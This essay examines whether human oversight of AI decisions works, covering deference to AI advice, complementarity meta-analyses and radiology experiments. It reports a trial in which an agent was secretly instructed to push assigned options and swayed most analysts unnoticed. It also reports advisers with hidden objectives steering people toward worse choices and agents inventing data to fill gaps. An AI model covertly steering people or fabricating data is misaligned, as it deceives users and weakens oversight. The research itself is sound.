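Advice beats full autonomy when ρ is above about 0.90. At 0.95 it is worth 126, and at 0.2 only 40.

That threshold depends on whose preferences we use to measure success. The robot's bridge gives the robot an immediate reward of 20 but gives the person a loss of 15. If we use the person's rewards throughout and weight the future as the robot does, the robot's bridge is worth about 85 and the safe one about 23. Advice is then the better choice once ρ exceeds roughly 0.57. So full autonomy looks much better when we measure success by the robot's preferences.

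In computer simulations of the same problem, the best advice also depended on the person's attention. Near one bridge, recommending that she cross was the better choice only when her attention was high. These simulations also used equations to represent people, and Shekhar and colleagues present the model as a way to represent such interactions, not to predict how anyone will respond.

### The numbers behind the disagreement

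Supporters of human control and supporters of autonomous agents disagree largely about d, the share of errors that people catch. Those who favor human control expect a doctor with time and training to catch most of the serious errors. Those who favor autonomous agents can point to coding agents, where an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Both groups can use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions, and experiments are needed to measure how often people defer to AI systems.

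They also differ in what they assume the person knows. The executor model and the human-control model both depend on the doctor knowing something the AI system doesn't, such as that the man lives alone. If the hospital adds a household field to its records, the system gains that information and there is less reason to hand him over to the doctor. A doctor who examines fewer patients also has fewer chances to learn anything the system doesn't know.

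Both quantities therefore change with the arrangement. Shekhar and colleagues' earlier outline of their model, *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (2026), makes the related point that a system deciding whether to involve a person also has to consider how that choice will affect her later engagement.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate what can happen to d. In their model, an organisation has both an automated checker and human experts, and decides how much practice to pay for. The better the checker, the less an hour of practice adds while the checker works. In their illustration, an organisation with a very good checker pays for no routine practice. It detects 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, but its staff detect only 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails. With a less informative checker, detection is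 86.8 per cent while the checker works and 75 per cent when it first fails. These figures are calculated from the model, not measured in real staff.

Staff can make up part of the difference by becoming more suspicious. In the same illustration, letting false alarms rise from 5 to 20 per cent of correct items raises detection from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent. In 1,000 cases with 50 errors, staff would catch about 15 more errors but raise about 140 more false alarms. A doctor can raise d by distrusting everything, so a hospital can't judge its doctors by d alone.

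The choice is hardest when d is low. If the hospital drops the check because its doctors catch only 10 per cent of the errors, they lose practice that might have improved their detection. If it keeps the check to give them practice, it loses 1.45 units per patient at first and continues to lose until they catch 39 per cent.

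## Does the person with the final say make the decision?

A hospital that keeps the check assumes that the doctor adds her own judgment when she signs. The formula for when a check is worthwhile can test that assumption only where the AI system makes mistakes, and many decisions contain no error to catch. For example, it was defensible to compare the man with pneumonia to either the 3,000 past patients or the 60 who also lived alone. If the system recommends the 3,000 and the doctor agrees, she hasn't missed a mistake, but the recommendation may be the reason he was sent home.

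Experts who work with an AI agent usually assume that the agent writes the code while they make the decisions that matter. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) introduces a trial that tested this assumption, and *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports it in full. The trial concerns choices where two answers are defensible, like the one between 3,000 patients and 60.

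### The agent's opinion, set by coin flip

The researchers gave data about a fictional farming cooperative to 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or treatment. The cooperative had offered its members a voluntary advisory service, and its board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the board's test was whether the service raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent. The board did not define productivity.

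Each analyst worked with Claude Code and made four decisions in reaching a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options, and the last column adds why each choice matters.

| Decision | One option | The other option | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | A farm that grows more by spending more may improve only on the first |
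| How to compare farms | Compare their levels, adjusting for known differences | Compare how much each group changed over time | The second removes fixed differences between farms, but assumes both groups would otherwise have changed alike |
| Which farms to cover | Those that enrolled | The full membership | Farms that chose to join may gain more than the rest would |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production | Large farms dominate the second |

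Any of these can change whether the result meets the board's threshold. Suppose nine small farms each gain 5 per cent, while a tenth, which produces as much as the other nine together, gains nothing. It is correct to say either that the average farm gains 4.5 per cent, which meets the threshold, or that the cooperative's total output rises by 2.5 per cent, which does not.

For each of the four decisions, and for the recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, explains that hidden instructions told the agent to promote its option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had been given an option to promote.

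### How far the analysts followed

Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. A coin flip determined that option, so they would have chosen it half the time if the agent had no influence.

Herdağdelen and colleagues' main measure of influence is how much more likely analysts were to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points, which describes the same behaviour as the 86 per cent figure. If the agent prefers yield per hectare for 100 analysts and yield per unit of cost for another 100, about 86 of the first group and 14 of the second choose yield per hectare. If nobody picks an option to defy the agent, the coin toss that set the agent's preference determined 72 per cent of the decisions. In the other 28 per cent, the analyst would have made the same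 choice whichever option the agent favoured, and half of those choices matched the agent's preference by chance.

When analysts had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60 per cent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. But KIberblick reports that in 77 per cent of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and that in 39 per cent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

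The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a weaker effect of about 17 points. This was not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.069). Each analyst made only one recommendation, so the researchers had a quarter as much data here as on the analytical decisions. A rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 35 points. The lean also appeared to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this was not significant either (p = 0.110).

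The agent may have influenced the recommendation through the earlier decisions. Among analysts who recommended either extending the service or ending it, the agent's leans on the four earlier decisions alone predicted the recommendation 82 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 72-point effect, but the result is what one would expect when the board's threshold is 3 to 4 per cent and the choice of weights can move the estimate by two points.

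Afterwards, most analysts remembered their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments to justify their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. No analyst guessed that the agent's preferences had come from outside. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the others.

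Turner infers that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. An older experiment with estate agents, which The Transmitter describes, found something similar without any AI. Researchers gave the agents listings with manipulated prices, and the prices swayed their valuations as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the professionals mostly insisted that they had relied on the property's features and their own judgment.

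We can't tell from the trial why the analysts accepted the agent's case. Some may have found it convincing, and others may have gone along with it because it was there. The result is the same for the cooperative's board, but the remedy might differ, because analysts who were persuaded need to hear the other argument and those who went along need a reason to care about the decision.

### Fewer flaws, and other cautions

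The analysts who used AI also seem to have done better work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI and 6 per cent of those done with it, and median times of 90 and 65 minutes respectively. But another Chinese report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), says that 11 of the 61 analysts recruited chose to work without AI. The percentages would then come to about six analyses out of 11 and three out of 50, and the groups were not randomly assigned. People who turn down the tool may differ in skill or patience from people who accept it. The AI probably explains some of so wide a gap, but the trial can't show how much. This is also the only result that favours Anthropic's product rather than counting against it.

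The main finding is also limited because it comes from 50 people doing one task, with synthetic data and no real farmers waiting for an answer. The participants knew the methods but were new to agriculture, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. Someone who had worked for a cooperative for a decade might have had firm views on what productivity means. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so it gives less protection against picking whichever analysis looks best. This matters little for an effect of 72 points, but more for the borderline results.

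The most serious limitation is that the hidden instructions made the agent argue harder than it might have otherwise. But the agent had preferences even without them. When the researchers ran it with no assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Ordinary users therefore also get advice shaped by the agent's preferences, which tend to be the same for everyone.

### An influence with no error in it

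Most research on automation bias concerns incorrect output. In a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, also described by The Transmitter, the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. The researchers could count the cancers that readers missed because each case had a correct answer.

A more recent example is an experiment published in November 2026 and summarised in *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026). Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI system whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90 per cent to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Only 12.5 per cent of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly.

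In the last stage the system was always wrong, so physicians could be right only by disagreeing with it. By that measure they caught about 58 per cent of its errors, well above the 39 per cent at which checking became worthwhile in the hospital's example. But most of them didn't notice that anything had changed, which is less reassuring because doctors who don't know that a system has deteriorated won't report it or stop using it.

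Studies like these can define appropriate reliance as accepting the system's answer when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that this definition requires a right answer. In their trial both options were defensible, so agreeing with the agent was never a mistake on any single decision, and a colleague reviewing one analyst's report for errors would have found nothing to object to. The agent's influence can be seen only by comparing many analysts, half of whom have an agent that leans toward the other option.

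This may also explain why expertise gave so little protection. According to IT之家, none of experience, education, self-rated skill or trust in AI reliably changed how far the analysts followed the agent. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found a clearer benefit from expertise when 20 professionals used an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. However, that test had invalid answers for an expert to find. The study was also small, and having to think aloud may have made all the participants more careful.

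Advice can also be dishonest, and people who find it helpful can still be misled. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Two of the advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option. They multiplied the odds that a person would prefer that option by roughly five to eight, yet in the financial scenarios 87 per cent of people called one of them helpful and 79 per cent the other. Each decision had a best option by design, so the study measured harm. The analysts' agent, by contrast, led them to the outcome it was promoting without telling them anything false.

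### Reasons that make a recommendation harder to refuse

The agent in the coin-flip trial always argued for its option, so the trial can't separate the effect of its arguments from the effect of simply hearing a recommendation. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone, describes an experiment on screening proposals that comes closer to doing so. Researchers affiliated with Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington had 228 experienced evaluators assess nearly 50 submissions to an MIT innovation challenge. One group worked without AI, another saw a language model's verdict (pass or reject), and a third saw the verdict with written reasons. The researchers then compared everyone's decisions with those of a panel of four experts.

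Evaluators who worked alone reached the same verdict as the model 54 per cent of the time. Those who saw the model's verdict agreed with it about 75 per cent of the time, whether or not it came with reasons. Seeing the verdict therefore raised agreement by about 21 percentage points.

Evaluators who saw only the model's recommendation made decisions closer to the expert panel's. Adding the model's reasons removed that improvement. The harm was greatest when the model recommended rejection, because evaluators then rejected more proposals that the experts would have kept. Evaluators agreed with the model about equally often in both groups, so the reasons seem to have changed which recommendations they accepted more than how many.

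The researchers suggest that fluent reasons make readers feel they understand more than the reasoning justifies. Rejecting a proposal is also easy to justify, since it commits nobody to spending money. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with four experts about early-stage ideas, which is a less reliable standard than a biopsy. Still, the result counts against the expectation that explanations make people more critical. If the hospital's system adds a well-written paragraph to its 4 per cent figure, the doctor may understand the recommendation better and be less likely to ask who is at home.

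She still needs some reasons, though. A plain note of what the estimate left out would give her something to check against the patient, and the experiment didn't test that kind of explanation.

### Whose authority, and how many opinions?

On 7 November 2026 the management scholar Nicolai Foss published an essay about the trial, which *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) summarises. Foss applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to the trial. The analysts had the right to make every decision, but the agent had a large share of the effective control. Foss adds that an AI agent isn't a subordinate with incentives of its own, and that the trial doesn't show that experts generally defer at such rates.

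The comparison is useful, but in Aghion and Tirole's model the superior approves proposals because the subordinate knows more. The analysts in the trial had the same data as the agent and had passed a test of causal inference, and no further information would have revealed the correct way to weight a farm. The agent's advantage was that it usually spoke first and argued for only one side. Real authority may therefore be easier to acquire than Aghion and Tirole's model implies, and giving the doctor more information won't necessarily restore hers.

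Foss says that oversight requires a reviewer to have enough expertise to know what would make a recommendation doubtful, enough independence to consider alternatives, and effective authority, which includes time and freedom from pressure to approve. He thinks the trial bears most directly on independence. Heil gives an everyday example, from a workshop on Microsoft's Copilot, of how an answer can limit what people think to check. The assistant's sources were out of date. The users conscientiously checked that the sources existed, but didn't think to check whether they were current.

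The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for the same independence in September 2026, writing that "the mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough and that a reviewer should form a view that the system's output hasn't simply shaped. Digital Society & Policy's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), a blog post about the committee's report, adds that the reviewer must have the practical power to act on that view in the time available. The trial shows that the committee's standard would be hard to enforce, because an inspector who interviewed the analysts would have heard sound reasons, an accurate account of what they did, and in most cases no mention of the agent.

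Foss's most practical point is that when several departments in an organisation approve an investment after consulting the same AI system, they may agree only because they all adopted its assumptions. In the trial, the agent without an assigned lean made the same combination of choices in 91 per cent of 123 supplementary runs, which suggests that this effect could be strong.

Suppose three departments each choose between two defensible options. If they choose independently and favour neither, all three agree a quarter of the time. If each follows the same model in 86 per cent of cases, all three agree about 64 per cent of the time (0.86³ + 0.14³). The board then sees much more consensus without learning anything more about which option is better.

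If two doctors independently catch 60 per cent of an AI system's errors each, both will miss 16 per cent. If they have read the same persuasive summary and overlook the same things, both will miss 40 per cent, and the second doctor will catch no additional errors. A hospital that wants a second opinion should get it from someone who hasn't seen the first opinion or the system's output.

### When following the adviser is right

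Deference can still be reasonable. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice without understanding it is usually being sensible. Foss accepts that an AI system may lead people to better assumptions or catch errors they would have missed, and that some decisions may be better left to it. In the coin-flip trial, both options were acceptable, so an analyst who took the agent's suggestion lost no accuracy and finished with what looks like cleaner work.

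This isn't a good defence, because the choice mattered to the cooperative's board. Some ways of weighting a farm would have ended the service. The board thought it was getting an analyst's judgment, and had no way of knowing that much of it had come from a coin flip, or in ordinary use from a model's habits.

Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) carries the abstract of an essay by the law professor Thomas A. Smith on the harder case, in which the machine's advice is better than the person's own judgment. Smith grants that deferring to such advice is often rational, but argues that the effects add up over a career and may wear down the abilities that human control depends on. He thinks telling people to be braver won't help, because each decision to defer was sound.

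He also notices that institutions often demand a justification only from those who depart from a recommendation. At the hospital, agreeing with the system might take one click, while overruling it requires a written explanation. With twenty patients waiting, an undecided doctor will agree. A count of how often doctors agree with the system will then partly reflect the extra work of overruling it. The hospital could remove that pressure by asking for a sentence of explanation whether or not the doctor agrees, either in every case or in a random sample.

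Deferring to an adviser is easiest to defend on technical questions that have a right answer, when someone has checked the adviser's record. It is hardest to defend on the choice of criteria for a decision, because a record of accuracy can't show that the criteria are right. Whether the agent was right to count every farm equally, for example, depends on whether the cooperative exists to help farmers or to increase its harvest.

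### Committing first, or hearing both sides

One popular remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the AI system's, which is the reason for hiding the pneumonia estimate until the doctor has examined the man. In the heart-sound experiment, which tested this remedy, physicians who committed to an answer first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last stage they were right 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for the other group.

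That result comes from a single laboratory task in which 38 per cent of the physicians were still in training and the system failed far more abruptly than most real ones do. With 48 people divided between two groups, some of the gap could be chance. Still, the result is enough to show that a hospital can't assume the remedy works. The coin-flip trial offers limited, mixed evidence. When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, 60 per cent switched and 40 per cent held on, while across all decisions only 14 per cent ended up against the agent. Analysts who state a view early may have firmer views to begin with, so this doesn't show that making everyone state one would help.

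Committing first also leaves a record, which is useful even if it doesn't improve anyone's accuracy. If the doctor writes "admit" before she sees the estimate and "discharge" afterwards, the hospital can see that she changed her decision and ask her why. Without the first entry, the hospital can see only that she agreed with the system.

The other leading proposal is for the AI system to argue both sides. Herdağdelen and colleagues and the researchers who ran the proposal-screening experiment both suggest this, but neither team tested it. It addresses what seems to have gone wrong in the trial, where the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. But the same system would write both arguments and choose which two options to argue for. A fair debate between the ward and home would still leave out the nurse's visit if the system hadn't identified it as an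 option.

KIberblick also reports a proposal to make decision points visible as they come up, so that an analyst notices when she is choosing a weight and not just running code. The trial didn't test this either. It has some indirect support from everyday use, where Anthropic finds that people refuse an agent's plans far more often than its routine permission requests. Mitchell and colleagues complain that guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to audit, review and double-check, but the software gives them almost no tools for doing so.

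In the meantime, organisations can measure deference by copying the trial. The hospital could take old cases, where nobody's care is at stake, and have the system favour the 3,000 patients in a random half of them and the 60 in the other half. If the doctors' choices follow whichever group the system was assigned to favour, their signatures are not evidence of independent judgment on that question. The doctors would have to agree to such tests in advance, without knowing which cases were tests.

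Turner's own rule is to explain, before signing an analysis, why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. An agent can do most of this work. Four decisions with two options each allow 16 analyses, and software can run them all in the time an analyst once needed for one. If 14 of the 16 pass the board's test, the choice of weights hardly matters. If the result depends on whether large farms count for more, the analyst can ask the board whether they should, since it never defined productivity.

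## Do people and AI decide better together than apart?

Nobody could mark the analysts' choices right or wrong, but many other decisions have a right answer, or at least one that a panel of specialists can agree on. For these, researchers can measure whether a person and an AI system show complementarity, meaning that the two together do better than either would alone.

A person and an AI system should decide better together than either does alone, not just better than the person does alone. If a doctor judges 80 per cent of patients correctly, an AI system 90 per cent, and the two together 85 per cent, the system has helped the doctor, but the patients would have done better with the system alone.

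### Picking a side in 26 disagreements

Suppose the doctor and the AI system each decide whether to admit the same 100 pneumonia patients to a ward or send them home. The doctor decides correctly for 80 patients and the system for 90. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong about a patient when the system is wrong than when it is right.

| | AI system right | AI system wrong |
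|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 18 | 2 |

They disagree about 26 patients. If she always defers to the system, the pair is right about 90 patients, the same as the system alone: the 72 they both get right, plus the 18 disagreements in which the system is right. To beat that, she has to choose the right answer in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements, or 69 per cent.

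She can't get there by following a fixed rule. If she always insists on her own view, she is right in 8 of the 26 disagreements. If she tosses a coin, she is right in about 13, and the pair scores 85. She has to recognise most of the 8 patients the system is wrong about and still accept its answer for most of the other 18. If she does this for 6 of the 8 and 15 of the 18, the pair scores 93.

If a is the AI system's accuracy and p is the person's, the share she has to get right is

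a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

When the system's accuracy rises to 98 per cent, this share rises to about 92 per cent. A perfect referee could then help at most 1.6 patients in 100, down from 8. Pairing the system with a doctor therefore becomes harder to justify as the system improves, even if the doctor is as good as ever.

Assuming that the doctor's and the system's errors are independent is optimistic, because they often look at the same X-ray. Suppose she is also wrong about half of the patients that the 90 per cent system gets wrong. They now disagree about only 20 patients. To beat the system alone, she has to pick the right answer for more than 75 per cent of those, and even picking correctly every time would bring accuracy to only 95 per cent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows theoretically that an informative AI signal can make a person's decisions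 worse when it overlaps with her own information and she misjudges how the two are related.

### Two meta-analyses, before and after generative AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results were on different scales, so the paper compared them using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

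People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the pairs gained 0.19, but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance. When the paper came out in a journal that October, MIT Sloan (2024) announced that teams "showed much potential" in creative tasks, which is an optimistic reading of that result, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

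Whether people or the AI were better alone mattered even more. The pair beat both when people were better (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One research team used the same screen, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for several tasks, two of which appear below. The last two columns are estimates, made by applying the arithmetic above to cases where only the person or only the AI was right, again assuming independent errors.

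| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together | Right picks needed | Right picks made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 69% | about 60% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 61% | about 86% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for choosing between their own answer and the AI's when the two differ.

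In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. The overall loss therefore mostly reflects that one arrangement, which the hospital also uses. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than either people or AI alone, but again the gain could be due to chance.

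Most of the AI in these experiments was not generative, so the 2024 figures are out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in 2024, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduces this shortfall to 0.20.

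Only 54 of the 451 experiments had tested the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether there was complementarity. The coin-flip trial didn't test the agent alone either. Its analysts produced work with fewer serious flaws when they used an agent, which suggests that the agent helped them, but the trial can't show whether they improved on what the agent would have done alone.

In the newer experiments, pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This supports setting a level of automation for each part, and counts against having a person review every answer on tasks the AI does better. But the finding is a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models were probably out of date by the time the results appeared.

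### Radiologists with and without AI

Experiments on chest X-rays show how a person and an AI system can waste good information when they work together. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. For each patient, the radiologists also saw the clinical history, an AI system's estimates, both, or neither. The system, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays, received only the image. Five experienced chest specialists set the standard for a correct answer.

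The classifier alone matched the specialists better than 78 per cent of the radiologists did. A statistical formula that combined its estimates with a radiologist's would have beaten 86 per cent of them, so using both could have improved accuracy. Yet radiologists who saw the AI's estimates were no more accurate on average, although they moved their own estimates about 18 per cent closer to the AI's and took about 4 per cent longer. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate.

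The average conceals gains and losses that cancel out. The AI's estimates helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the condition is present:

new log-odds = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds

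An ideal reader would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only the evidence that the AI adds to what she already knows. The radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the proper weight. They also treated its estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition. A radiologist and an AI assess the same shadow on a patient's scan, and she puts the risk at 20 per cent while the AI puts it at 30. Because the AI's estimate is above the 10 per cent base rate, she treats it as further evidence of the condition, and the formula raises her estimate to about 30 per cent. If the AI picked up nothing that she had missed, she should have stayed at 20.

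Double counting does more damage here than distrust. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight still revises their judgment in the right direction, though not far enough. But if they count the same shadow twice, once from their own reading and again from the AI's, they can revise it in the wrong direction.

### Whole cases to one or the other

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. Their rule picks the option with the lowest total of

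m × expected errors + cost of the radiologist's time

Here m is the cost of a missed diagnosis in dollars. A false alarm costs half as much, which is roughly the ratio the radiologists' recommendations imply. A radiologist's reading costs 10 dollars and the AI's costs nothing.

If a missed diagnosis costs 100 dollars, a radiologist is worth paying only if she prevents the equivalent of at least one miss per ten cases. Radiologists working alone made errors equivalent to about 12 misses per 100 cases, so few cases leave that much room for improvement, and the AI should decide almost all of them. If a miss costs 10,000 dollars, she needs to prevent only one miss per thousand cases. For airspace opacity, a clouding of the lung that pneumonia can cause, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases once a miss is expensive enough, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate.

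The most accurate split of work between radiologists and AI made fewer errors than radiologists reading every case alone, and it saved about $5 worth of time per case. It resembles the chest X-ray system that read each image first and deferred to a physician when uncertain.

This result favours a scale of automation, with the level set for each patient, over having people and AI think through every case together. But it covers only one kind of sharing, in which radiologists saw a percentage on a screen and couldn't question it. They had seen only 50 practice examples, and if they had combined the two sources correctly, many more cases would have gone to the radiologist and AI together. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for generative AI. Dividing cases by the AI's confidence also leaves out whatever isn't in the patient's record.

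### When AI alone matches the pair

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested such a split on people instead of only calculating it. In 2024, they paid members of an online panel to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The participants could search the web, unlike the AI, GPT-4o, which gave each statement a probability of being true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to match how often such statements were true.

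A first round with 1,501 people suggested that the AI should decide whenever its probability was below 33 or above 69 per cent. In the second round, about 2,000 other people worked under different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
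| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% |

The AI alone did at least as well as people who saw its estimate for every statement. Those people scored 73.5 per cent in the first round, so the two are best treated as equal. Dividing the statements between people and the AI beat both approaches, scoring 1.6 points higher than the AI alone. Once the confident cases were removed, showing people the AI's estimate made no measurable difference.

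People added something here, perhaps mainly because they could look things up. In the first round, they reported using outside sources for 64 per cent of statements, but current AI systems can search the web too. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best split would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This projection from how people behaved in 2024 agrees with the arithmetic of the 98 per cent system and favours the autonomous agent for this task.

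Unlike the radiologists, the participants erred mainly by trusting themselves too much. They gave the AI nearly the right weight, but 29 per cent of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may trust outside advice but misjudge their own abilities. If so, a hospital would have to teach its doctors when to believe the system, while a website that uses volunteers would have to teach them when to doubt their own judgment.

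Where the law or the hospital's rules require a person to make every decision, the AI can't decide alone, so the relevant comparison is between people with and without its help. Seeing the AI's estimate raised people's accuracy by about 3.5 points, and a simpler estimate with only three possible values worked just as well. This is good news for supporters of human control, but requiring a person to make every decision still lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points compared with the best split of decisions between people and the AI.

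### Asking people about part of a case

A hospital could also send a person only part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies which parts of a judgment to send to a person after an AI has roughly assessed all of them. Its rule favours parts that matter a great deal to the outcome and where the person's judgment is hardest to predict from the AI's assessment. In a test on peer reviews, which were broken down into ten aspects, predictions that used human judgments on three well-chosen aspects were as good as those that used all ten.

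The human judgments came from existing reviews, so nobody has yet shown that reviewers asked only three questions would answer them equally well. If they did, that would support shared cognition under human control, since Tan and colleagues describe how a person could still make the final decision. The pneumonia system could use the blood results directly and ask the doctor how the man would cope at home.

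The opposite question is when to show the person the AI's information. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a method that reveals information only when it is expected to reduce the person's errors by enough. On standard datasets, this beat both showing everything and showing nothing. In two studies with people, it could also beat letting them choose what to see, but the advantage varied between tasks. One possible reason is that people follow advice less when it arrives automatically than when they ask for it, so a doctor may make better use of an estimate she requested than one that appeared on her screen unasked.

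### Work that doesn't come as a list of questions

In most of these experiments, someone had already turned the work into questions with a few possible answers. Most jobs don't come in that form, and people have kept a clearer advantage in those jobs.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compares step by step how people and AI agents did the same recorded tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents tried to solve almost everything by writing code, even design tasks that people do by eye. Their work was worse than the people's, and they often invented data to cover gaps in it. An invented figure looks just like a real one in the finished product, so this result favours arrangements in which a person can follow the steps, such as the executor model or shared cognition under human control.

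Those agents are now more than a year old. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has since tested newer models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people. The two best models averaged 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

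*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes another round that Epoch published in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to stay with their first attempt and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

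That last weakness matters most for dividing authority, because a model that can't recognise better work is a poor choice to set the criteria, decide when the work is finished or make the final judgment. For research of this kind, the November results therefore favour keeping a person in control rather than letting the agent work autonomously, even if the model writes most of the draft.

These results still come from one small organisation, Epoch, whose staff were grading possible replacements for themselves. Epoch also compared the models with an employee's standard, not with an employee who uses a model. The test therefore shows that people still add something the models lack, but not that a person and a model do best together. The bird-picture results give some reason to expect that they would, since pairs tend to gain when the person is the stronger partner, though the employee would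 still have to find and fix the model's mistakes.

### Accurate by whose standard?

All these comparisons count errors, and someone has to decide how much each kind of error matters. Suppose two AI systems are each right about 900 of 1,000 pneumonia patients. The first sends home 20 patients who should have stayed and keeps 80 who could have left. The second sends home 80 who should have stayed and keeps 20 who could have left. If a dangerous discharge counts as 100 units of harm and an unnecessary stay as 10, the first system causes 2,800 units of harm and the second 8,200. A manager who considers an unnecessary stay as bad as a dangerous discharge would rate the two systems equally.

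The radiology experiments involve the same kind of choice. Depending on m, the AI should decide nearly every case or only about half of them, and experiments on radiologists can't determine how heavily a missed diagnosis should count. The radiologists' recommendations implied that they considered a false alarm half as bad as a miss, but an insurer or a patient who dreads further tests might disagree.

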